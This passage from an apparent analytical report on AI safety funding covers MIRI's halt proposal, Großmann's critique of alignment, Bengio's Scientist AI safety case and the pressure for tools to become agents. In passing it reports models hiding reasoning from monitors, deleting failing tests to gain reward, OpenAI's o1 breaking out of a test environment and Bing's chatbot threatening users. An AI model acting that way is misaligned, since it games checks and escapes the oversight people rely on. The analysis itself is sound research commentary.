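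By 2026 MIRI's position was that the world should stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's governance team had compared four ways governments might respond to AI, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), Soares wants researchers to concentrate on specialised uses of AI such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars, which resembles the fourth approach in the 2022 post.

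MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, while it was scaling back its alignment research and looking for a new plan (MIRI, 2024). Spending rose again after MIRI moved to policy and communication. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and, in its median projection, $8 million in 2026 (MIRI, 2025). Donors then gave it roughly $16 million, including $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

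### Großmann's case against alignment as the goal

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something people can solve once and for all, after which AI development can safely resume. He quotes MIRI's call for a halt as an example. He argues that alignment isn't well defined, that nobody can guarantee it where it is defined, and that it wouldn't be enough even if somebody achieved it.

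Großmann's argument about definition starts from the difference between a bad outcome and a misaligned system. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers would have been delighted. If transformers later caused great harm, anyone judging by results would have to call that system misaligned, even though it did what everyone wanted at the time. Großmann concludes that people must set the target in advance, or they can call any failure misalignment afterwards.

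Specifying what AI should be aligned with is difficult because people disagree about values, and their behaviour is only partial evidence of what they want. Even removing bias from a model's word associations requires judging, for example, that linking "queen" with "female" is legitimate and linking "receptionist" with "female" is a stereotype. Values also change, and AI can change them, since people who talk to AI systems every day may come to accept things they would once have rejected. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says people would still have to define a fair process.

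These are serious problems for a system that advises millions of people on contested questions. They matter less for catastrophic risk, because hardly anyone disputes that an AI system should not kill people or break into a hospital's computers. A developer can write down that target in advance, as Großmann requires.

Großmann supports his second claim with the impossibility proofs and with problems that arise in training and use. Developers train a model on an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and in experiments, stronger training first improved the real result and then made it worse. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. Useful and harmful knowledge also overlap. For example, a model writing a secure chat program might find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library. If it avoids the faulty function, an attacker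 may learn from the workaround where the flaw is.

His third claim is that aligned systems can still cause harm together, or through their effects on society. When a police force uses software to decide where to patrol, officers record more crime in the places they visit, and the software then sends them back there. Another study he cites compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built on models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Großmann admits that none of the group studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they are not strong enough evidence for his claim.

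He concludes that resources should go now to reducing the harm AI does and making institutions more resilient, because waiting for a solution that may never come delays measures people already need. He wants researchers to simulate how groups of agents interact, and society to keep monitoring AI's effects after release instead of relying on a single certificate. Whoever deploys an agent should remain identifiable and accountable for what it does. Developers and officials should be ready to respond together if agents start flooding a government's public comment system.

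Großmann doesn't want alignment research to end, and says much of it gives useful insight into how models fail. His third claim would justify spending on resilience even if alignment worked perfectly, so it is a reason to add that spending rather than take the money from alignment.

Resilience is also a poor substitute for alignment if the main danger is extinction, because a society has to survive a disaster to recover from it. Some resilience work, such as securing computer networks, would make it harder for an AI system to seize control, but most of Großmann's proposals address harms that people could notice and repair. A funder who has given up on alignment and fears an uncontrollable superintelligence has more reason to fund restrictions on building one.

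### Whether the total should fall

If alignment is infeasible, anything else that reduces the danger becomes more valuable. If the risk is 50%, spending is still worthwhile in the corrected version of Jones's model as long as other measures could remove about a fortieth of that risk. So a funder can justify a much smaller total only if they also believe that restriction and resilience are close to hopeless.

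Restriction faces large obstacles. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty between the United States and China is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect the two presidents to make a deal only after an AI system has killed many people, for instance by cutting off power to much of a country for a month. Even then, they say, the United States could not confidently verify that China had stopped, because it lacks the technology.

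The forecast is speculative, but a funder can pay to develop the missing technology before any deal exists. Some alignment researchers could do this work, since it is technical.

There are some signs of political interest in a ban. Andrea Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026, with cross-party support, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, and introducing a bill is a long way from passing one. Still, when people called a ban impossible in 2022, few legislators had considered it.

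Philanthropic spending could fall even if society as a whole spent more. A campaign for a halt may not be able to use hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and governments would probably pay for most of the inspections if they agreed to a halt.

### What alignment research could still contribute

If alignment cannot be achieved, some alignment research would still be useful for persuading people who think it can be. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented from the organization's change of strategy in a footnote to its 2024 update. She expected technical evidence aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also wanted research on safety standards, since regulators don't yet know what to measure.

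If alignment cannot be achieved, research that shows how models fail is still worth funding, as are better ways to measure failure. The case for funding methods that make current models behave better is weaker, because they could make a halt seem less urgent without solving the underlying problem. Research on how models fail does not require companies to keep building more capable systems. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that existing models could occupy researchers for decades. For example, nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users.

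Research might also lower the risk without solving alignment, but how much it helps depends on how often AI systems would otherwise fail. Suppose that, without the research, they would cause an average of one catastrophic failure over some period. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%, and halving the failure rate lowers it to 39%. If the average were ten, halving the rate would lower the chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Großmann argues against settling for approximate alignment on the grounds that rare failures accumulate and spread. That argument is convincing in the second case but not in the first. Partial progress can also do harm if it makes a system just safe enough to sell.

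### Two uses of the same grant

We can use the made-up grant from the previous section to work out when a funder should switch away from alignment research. If the grant is spent on alignment research, it lowers a 10% risk by 0.5 percentage points when alignment is hard but feasible, and leaves a 50% risk unchanged when alignment is infeasible. Leaving aside the case where alignment is easy, let p be the probability that it is feasible. The grant then lowers risk by an expected 0.5p percentage points.

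Now suppose the same money would raise the probability of an effective halt by h, and that such a halt removes the whole risk. The expected reduction is

10hp + 50h(1 − p) = h(50 − 40p).

Work on a halt is the better use of the money when this exceeds 0.5p, or equivalently when p is below 50h/(0.5 + 40h). The last column of the table shows the results if alignment research lowers the risk by 0.1 points even when full alignment is infeasible.

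| Increase in the chance of a halt | Switch if p is below | Switch if p is below, with partial success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 56% | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 36% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | never |

Somebody who is 99% sure that alignment will fail, like the person in the 2022 post, should switch if the grant raises the chance of a halt by more than about one in 10,000. The threshold is much higher if alignment work can partly succeed, even for somebody certain that full alignment is infeasible. If that work would lower a 50% risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would remove one five-hundredth of the risk, so the grant would have to raise the chance of a halt by more than one in 500 to justify switching. Disagreements about partial success may therefore matter more to a funder than disagreements about whether anyone will ever solve alignment.

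The example overstates the case for a halt because it leaves out the medical and economic benefits that people would lose while AI development was stopped, and because it assumes that the halt lasts. If alignment is impossible, a ten-year halt only postpones most of the risk. If alignment is possible but slow, a ten-year halt raises p, and a funder who switched to campaigning for it should move some of the money back to alignment research once the halt begins.

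## Whether a model that only predicts would be safe

If nobody can align systems that pursue goals, developers could try to build capable systems that don't pursue any. Language models make this idea more plausible than it used to be, because the first stage of their training rewards them only for predicting text.

### What training to predict rewards

The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes the start of a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability was 80%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program slightly changes the numbers inside the model to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next passage.

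The model's predictions can't change the text it is trained on, because people wrote that text before training began. Unlike the vacuum cleaner, which could tip out its dust bin, the model can lower its penalty only by predicting better, so training never rewards it for influencing anything.

The fact that a model was trained only to predict doesn't prove that it has no goals. The training penalty depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so a network that had goals but predicted equally well would score the same. Hubinger estimates a 1–5% chance of catastrophic misalignment from text prediction alone.

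After this stage, companies also train chatbots on people's ratings and on whether tasks succeed. Both kinds of reward depend on what the model's output causes, so even a chatbot that only answers questions is no longer a pure predictor.

### Tools, oracles and simulators

The idea of a capable AI without goals is older than modern language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A far more capable tool could likewise calculate which action best achieves some aim and explain the likely results and the alternatives, but unlike an agent, it would not carry out the action.

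Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is a misleading example, because a driver wants something simple from a route and can easily check the result. A plan for ending a disease might have thousands of consequences. To select the ones worth mentioning, the tool would need an accurate model of what people care about, and building one is a large part of the alignment problem. This objection is strong against a tool that proposes plans, but weaker against a system that only estimates the probability of statements its users choose. Users of such a system still won't learn about dangers they don't think to ask about.

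*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies how people might confine a superintelligence and use it only to answer questions, as an "oracle". Confinement is necessary if the oracle has goals. Even the goal of giving correct answers is risky, because an oracle could make its answers correct by influencing events. Armstrong later proposed a remedy, the counterfactual oracle. A random device sometimes hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and training scores only the hidden answers. These answers can't influence the events they predict, so training rewards only accuracy. But the oracle learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is often not what the user wants to know.

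*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a language model to a physics engine for text. The same model can continue a doctor's letter or a swindler's email, and neither is evidence that the model shares the writer's goals. On this view, the characters may have goals while the model has none, and safety depends largely on which character a prompt leads the model to simulate.

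*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers how people could use such a model. A user could write the opening of a document that would be valuable if it existed, such as a future paper by an excellent alignment researcher, and let the model predict the rest. The danger is that the model may predict that misaligned AI systems will be writing a good deal of text by then. It would then complete the paper as one of those hostile systems would.

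The risk grows as users ask for more impressive documents, because a human is less likely to have written them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model assigns a 2% probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. If one exists, there is a 50% chance that it has planted any given kind of paper for people to find. If none exists, there is a 50% chance that human researchers have written a useful partial result, but only a 1% chance that they have written a complete solution to alignment. The chance that the model writes what the superintelligence would have written is then 2% when a user asks for the partial result and 51% when the user asks for the complete solution.

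Conditioning can still be a good bet if the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that this probability must be well below 50%. But careful prompting doesn't help if the predictor is itself a deceptive agent.

### Scientist AI

An ordinary language model predicts what somebody would write, and people often write things that aren't true, so even a harmless simulated author can be wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research underlies much of modern AI, wants a system that estimates what is true instead. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

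Bengio and his colleagues describe the idea, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They hope it could help people build smarter AI systems more safely, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. It could also suggest scientific hypotheses, or check the actions of other companies' agents and block the harmful ones. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares present systems to actors who imitate people, and his own to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. LawZero says agency depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to act, each a matter of degree. It tries to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

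Developers would begin by rewriting the training data so that every statement in it is true. They would enter proven theorems, direct measurements and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The rewritten data would contain only the fact that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025.

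The system then has to explain why people said what they did, and it must always consider the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose a company announces that its new drug works, and that it would do so with 95% probability if the drug works and 80% if it doesn't. The announcement then raises a 50% chance that the drug works to only 54%. A model trained to imitate would continue in the tone of the announcement. By weighing all the records together, the system is supposed to approach the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from neutral beliefs and updating on all the data.

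Users could then ask how likely the drug is to work, separately from how likely people are to say so. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that with enough data and computing power, such a system might not report everything it had learned, but people could trust its confident answers. Since future harm is rarely certain either way, he would ask about the probability itself, using questions that have a definite answer, such as whether the probability of an accident, given the data, is between 0.90 and 0.95.

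The rewriting step is a large gap in the plan, because the 2026 paper states what it must achieve without giving a finished method. Few statements outside mathematics and the sciences would be labeled as fact, so the system would have to learn what truth means from a narrow set of examples and apply it everywhere else. Asked which part might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that a statement's meaning inside the model drifts from its ordinary meaning, in which case the system could honestly answer a slightly different question from the one it was asked.

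The design also bars developers from rewarding or selecting a version of the predictor according to what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this restriction consequence-invariance. It rules out training on users' approval, and even choosing the version whose forecasts turned out best after release. Developers may use later events as data, but only as ordinary records for a new training run.

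A conventional program controls which of the predictor's answers are released. It uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the log-odds of some harm that the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the program would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from one in a million to ten in a million (an increase of 2.3) but release one that only doubled the chance (an increase of 0.7). Fourteen answers that each doubled the chance would together raise it from one in a million to 1.6%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmless-looking releases could add up in this way, and leave the design of an overall limit to future work.

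### The formal safety case

The posterior has no goals, since the starting beliefs and the data alone determine its answers. Real training will only approximate the posterior, and the approximation might be dangerous. The 2026 paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. The harm has to be one that a few random errors couldn't cause, such as an escape from human oversight.

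The argument makes four main assumptions:

1. The training penalty is zero only for a predictor that matches the posterior exactly.
2. Training is consequence-invariant, and nobody has chosen the starting beliefs or the data in order to steer the result.
3. Among randomly initialised predictors with about the same penalty, at most a fraction R is dangerous.
4. At any given level of penalty, training makes dangerous predictors at most C times as common as they were among the random ones.

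Under the theorem, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is never more than C × R at any point in training. The proof divides all possible predictors into bands by penalty. In every band, the dangerous share starts at R or less and training multiplies it by at most C, so it never exceeds C × R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed C × R either, whichever bands training reaches. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

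The proof is short because the result follows directly from assumptions 3 and 4. Assumptions 1 and 2 serve to make those two believable. Nobody can currently calculate R or C, and the theorem formally requires only that C is finite, so the bound could exceed 1 and be uninformative. The question is whether there are good reasons to expect both numbers to be small.

For R, Bengio's talk uses a comparison with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves to win, a player who moves at random wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper applies the same reasoning to a predictor that screens a chatbot's replies for harm to users' mental health. To do severe damage, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes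 all 10,000 errors.

Bengio and colleagues call this calculation illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the extreme rarity comes almost entirely from treating the errors as independent, which seems unlikely to be right for the predictors people worry about. A single internal fault that lowered every estimate of harm to users would cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a billion had such a fault, R would be at least one in a billion. That is still small, but if training made such predictors only a million times more common, the bound would reach one in a thousand.

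C is harder to judge. Training without rewards for consequences doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, which is an advantage over training an agent. However, a network that predicts people well must contain some machinery for working out how to achieve goals, because people do that. If this machinery makes dangerous patterns of error easier to form, training could favour them by accident. The paper proposes a useful test, which is to compare predictors with similar penalties and check whether anything that influences training, such as the gradients, also predicts which ones are dangerous. Researchers could also search directly for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

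A simpler result doesn't require assumptions 3 and 4. As computing power grows without limit, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. The result doesn't establish how close to the posterior the predictor must be to be safe.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off. The paper supports the weaker claim that the same training conditions should promote both if its premises hold. It separately assumes that the model can match today's language models, and it reports no experiments. The design also requires training from scratch on the rewritten data, so a developer couldn't simply convert an existing model.

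### Misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top

The safety case explicitly covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse. A terrorist can use a predictor with no goals to learn which change to a virus would make it spread faster, unless the guardrail blocks the answer. The paper leaves the guardrail's resistance to deliberate attack for later research.

The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, because it measures harm by the posterior's own estimates, which depend on the data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will rate it as safe, as would have happened with Großmann's drug research before the new pathogen appeared. The designers must also define harm in advance. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they can use a weaker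 one because the predictor never optimises for it.

The most important exclusion may be agents that use the predictor. A programmer could write a short loop that lists a thousand possible actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to make money, carries it out and repeats. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor still has none. One reader of the forum version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argued that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player, without any change to the program, as soon as somebody plays its top-rated move.

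The paper answers that the goal would then be in code that people can read and audit, instead of somewhere in billions of learned numbers. That would be a real improvement, but a readable goal can still be a bad one, and the argument for instrumental convergence applies to the loop as much as to any other agent. If staying switched on would help the loop make money, an honest predictor will report this, and the loop will act on it. The guardrail would have to recognise the danger, and the safety case leaves open whether it would do so reliably.

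### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the outcome when people act on it. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts the chance that a bank will fail this year. If it publishes a figure below 20%, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it publishes 20% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 99%. Both 5% and 99% would be accurate forecasts, so the goal of accuracy doesn't determine which one the system publishes.

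This example also shows why Bengio's design forbids selecting predictors by their accuracy after release. The average logarithmic penalty is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and about 0.06 for the 99% forecast, because a bank's failure is easier to predict in a panic. Developers who kept whichever version scored best in real use would therefore favour versions that start bank runs, even though nobody wanted any, and the predictor would have learned to influence the world.

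Bengio and colleagues train the predictor to treat publishing a forecast as an action and to predict what would follow from each possible forecast. The surrounding code then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate if published, using a published rule such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast would be accurate. If drivers avoid a road whenever the system predicts that a jam is likely, and crowd onto it whenever it predicts that one is unlikely, any published figure may prove wrong, and the code must either accept the smallest error or publish nothing. In the bank's case, whoever writes the rule decides whether the bank survives. That decision is at least visible, but it depends on values rather than evidence.

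A toy case in the paper shows how far consequence-invariance helps. A marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the chance of a step right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a goal could hold the marker near position 10 by forecasting that a step right is likely when the marker is below 10 and unlikely when it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it must treat left and right as mirror images, so any pull towards 10 requires an equal pull towards −10. It could still hold the marker near 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the situation's symmetries, and few real situations are this symmetrical.

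Simulated characters could also return. A Scientist AI ordinarily gives probabilities instead of writing in somebody's voice. But the paper argues that people could recover a language model's predictions from it by asking for the probability of each possible next token. The paper makes this point to show that the design loses none of a language model's predictive power. A developer who used it that way would have a text generator again, one that could imitate blackmailers and swindlers.

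### What systems that only answer have done

Nobody has built a full Scientist AI, but researchers have used a laboratory trial and several experiments on persuasion to measure how much harm chatbots could help people do through conversation alone.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 153 novices access to either leading language models or the internet only. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from genetic material. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people against five. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and even that could have been chance (p = 0.059).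 Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results suggest that a chatbot couldn't turn beginners into virologists in the summer of 2025, but they aren't strong evidence that the help was negligible. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large relative effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the models nearly doubling the completion rate. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who may be better able to use a model's advice, and models have improved a great deal since then.

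The evidence on persuasion is more worrying. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A system that can only talk may therefore be able to persuade people to take actions that it can't take itself.

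However, these systems were trying to persuade because the experimenters had given them that task. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training the models specifically for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This is what we would expect from Bengio's argument, since a model rewarded for its effect on the listener can earn more reward by saying false things. The result gives some support to consequence-invariance, but it doesn't show that a predictor trained without such rewards would have no goals.

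A Scientist AI wouldn't argue with anyone unprompted, but a campaigner could use its honest predictions to make a campaign more effective. They could ask it how likely a particular voter is to change sides after reading each of a thousand messages, then send that voter the most persuasive one.

### Whether building it counts as alignment research

If the design works, it removes the danger of an AI system resisting correction to protect its goals. It doesn't remove misuse, honest mistakes or self-fulfilling forecasts. It removes the danger from agents only if developers use predictors instead or a predictor can reliably check what the agents do. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 7 points from uncontrolled agents and 3 from misuse. If every developer switched to safe predictors, 3% would remain. If half of that could be removed, the removable risk would be 1.5%, slightly above the 1.2% at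 which spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected version of Jones's model. If the developers responsible for half the danger from agents didn't switch, the total would be 6.5%, and most of the case for a large budget would remain.

Somebody has to pay for the research before anyone can save this money. Making a predictor answer honestly, including on questions unlike those in its training, is alignment by the ordinary definition, although the target is much narrower than human values. The unsolved parts are also familiar to alignment researchers. One is the possibility that training produces a hidden optimiser inside the network. Another is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it has internally represented as true. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved ELK, because some of a network's beliefs may have no expression in language. Coefficient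 Giving is among their paper's supporters.

A funder who finds the approach promising therefore has a reason to move money within alignment research, towards testing assumptions 3 and 4 and building small versions of the system. The work may also need to go quickly. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach is technically sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter, given how fast the leading models are improving and how much it costs to match them. Despite proposing this design, Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

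## Whether models that do not act could be useful enough

A safe predictor lowers the risk only if people use it instead of agents. If agents are much more useful, somebody will probably build them. Suppose each developer able to build an agent has a 95% chance of choosing not to, independently of the others. The chance that none of them builds one is 77% with five developers and 36% with twenty. So how much a safe predictor lowers the risk depends on how much more useful agents are and how many developers could build them.

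### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known argument that agents will outcompete tools is in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He uses "tool" as Karnofsky did, to mean a system that supplies information and leaves the action to a person. Gwern replies that people who use Google Maps want to get to their destination without having to drive, rather than to get good directions.

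His economic argument is mostly about speed. When some steps of a process get faster and others don't, the slow ones come to take up most of the total time, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If a model takes one minute to choose each action and a person takes four minutes to approve it, removing the person makes the process five times faster. If a new model takes only a tenth of a minute, each step still takes 4.1 minutes with the person, so the new model hardly helps. Removing the person would then make the process 41 times faster.

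High-speed trading firms already leave people out of trading decisions for this reason. Gwern cites Knight Capital as an example of what can go wrong when nobody is in a position to step in. In 2012, its trading software lost the firm over $400 million in less than an hour.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments that allow computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were increasingly deciding the games.

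However, a process can keep some human approval without being nearly as slow. If the person in the example approved only one action in forty, the average step would take 0.2 minutes. The process would run at half the speed of an unsupervised agent, but about twenty times faster than if the person approved everything. The difficulty is knowing in advance which actions could do serious damage.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to learn from needs less data. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. It would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures to get within about a degree, but only ten if it could choose the temperatures, because it could start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. Gwern finds similar choices at every level, from which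 parts of an input a network concentrates on to which network a developer should train next. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain.

Much of this agency is harmless, though. A program that picks its own training photographs controls only which photographs it sees. Language models also gained most of their breadth by predicting text people had already written, the passive kind of learning that Gwern expected agents to beat.

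He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. But the proof covers only performance. A system that could act and chooses not to is more dangerous than one that can't act, so the proof doesn't show that agents are the better choice for someone who also cares about safety.

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. If a company asks a tool for the cheapest way to run its deliveries, the tool has to consider every resource the company owns, including itself. The best plan may be to let the tool dispatch the lorries. The tool could recommend this without having a hidden goal, because the recommendation may be correct.

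### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, instead pictured advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating or designing a machine part. Because one of these jobs is developing new services, the collection could do almost anything without any single system needing wide-ranging goals. Agents would exist, but only as one type of product.

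*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a 2019 workshop, starts from the observation that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". It argues that automating those tasks would make AI improve faster and faster without any agent that rewrites itself.

Drexler thinks human oversight need not slow basic research, because people can guide and monitor it from outside its fastest loop. The head of a laboratory, for example, can read the results each week without approving every experiment. Drexler also sees little competitive pressure to let AI systems make strategic decisions. This seems right for decisions that are few and important, since a company loses little by taking a day to decide whether to enter a new market, but wrong for the thousands of small decisions in writing software, where Gwern's argument about speed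 applies.

Drexler claims that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what the services provide. Someone might, however, want an AI system to run a shop at a profit. Separate services could set prices, order stock and write advertisements, but something has to keep deciding what each should do next. The owner could do this but would slow the system down, and if a language model does it instead, the model and the services together form an agent.

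Drexler warns in his report that services could help people build dangerous agents, and he calls for more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among services. The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". So he and Gwern disagree less than it appears. Drexler gives good reasons to think that people could get much of the value of AI from bounded services, but not to think that they will refrain from building agents.

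### How a predictor becomes an agent

It takes very little to turn a language model into an agent. Suppose someone wants to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong day after 29 February.

1. A short program sends the model the request, along with a list of commands it may use, such as reading a file, changing a file and running the calendar's tests.
2. The model predicts what text comes next. Its training data include many records of programmers at work, so it produces a plausible command, perhaps one that opens the file dealing with dates.
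3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model predicts the next command from the longer text, and the loop continues until the model writes that the job is done.

The same model still only assigns probabilities to tokens, and the goal is in the request, where anyone can read it.

An agent like this tends to fail at long tasks because its mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of success and the agent can't recover from errors, it completes a 100-step task only 13% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per step, it would succeed 90% of the time.

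Developers improve these odds with reinforcement learning on task success. They might let the model attempt the calendar repair eight times and run the tests after each attempt. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. One common method then makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (their score of 1 minus the average), and every token in the six failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. After many thousands of tasks, the model has learned to produce commands that lead to passing tests, even if no programmer would have written them.

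At this point the model loses the main safety advantage of a predictor, because its reward depends entirely on what its commands do. If the tests are badly protected, the model can get the same reward by deleting the failing test as by repairing the calendar.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that developers can't keep a model docile just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also says that companies are deliberately making models agentic because users want it.

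AI companies' advertising shows that they expect customers to pay for models that can work on long tasks and use computers. Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 4.8 for its consistency on "long-running work". In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promoted the model's ability to use computers and web browsers, and credited large investments in reinforcement learning, among other things. These descriptions reveal little about how much of the training used long tasks.

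### What companies use and pay for

Chatbots are still more widespread than agents. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reports a survey of 1,719 people about AI use in their organisations. About 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots, meaning it had moved beyond trials. About 20% said the same of agents, and a similar share said it of agents that write software.

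Large companies are adopting agents quickly. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

It is less clear how much these companies gain. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although more of the large organisations were using agents. Tinkoff and colleagues looked at 92 respondents who reported unusually large benefits from AI. Their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, so the most successful users seem to use both agents and human checking. The survey can't show whether agents caused the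 success, and all the answers are self-reported.

AI companies' revenue is stronger evidence that customers value agents. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to InterCapital. That was about 18% of the company's annual rate that month, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts at $14 billion.

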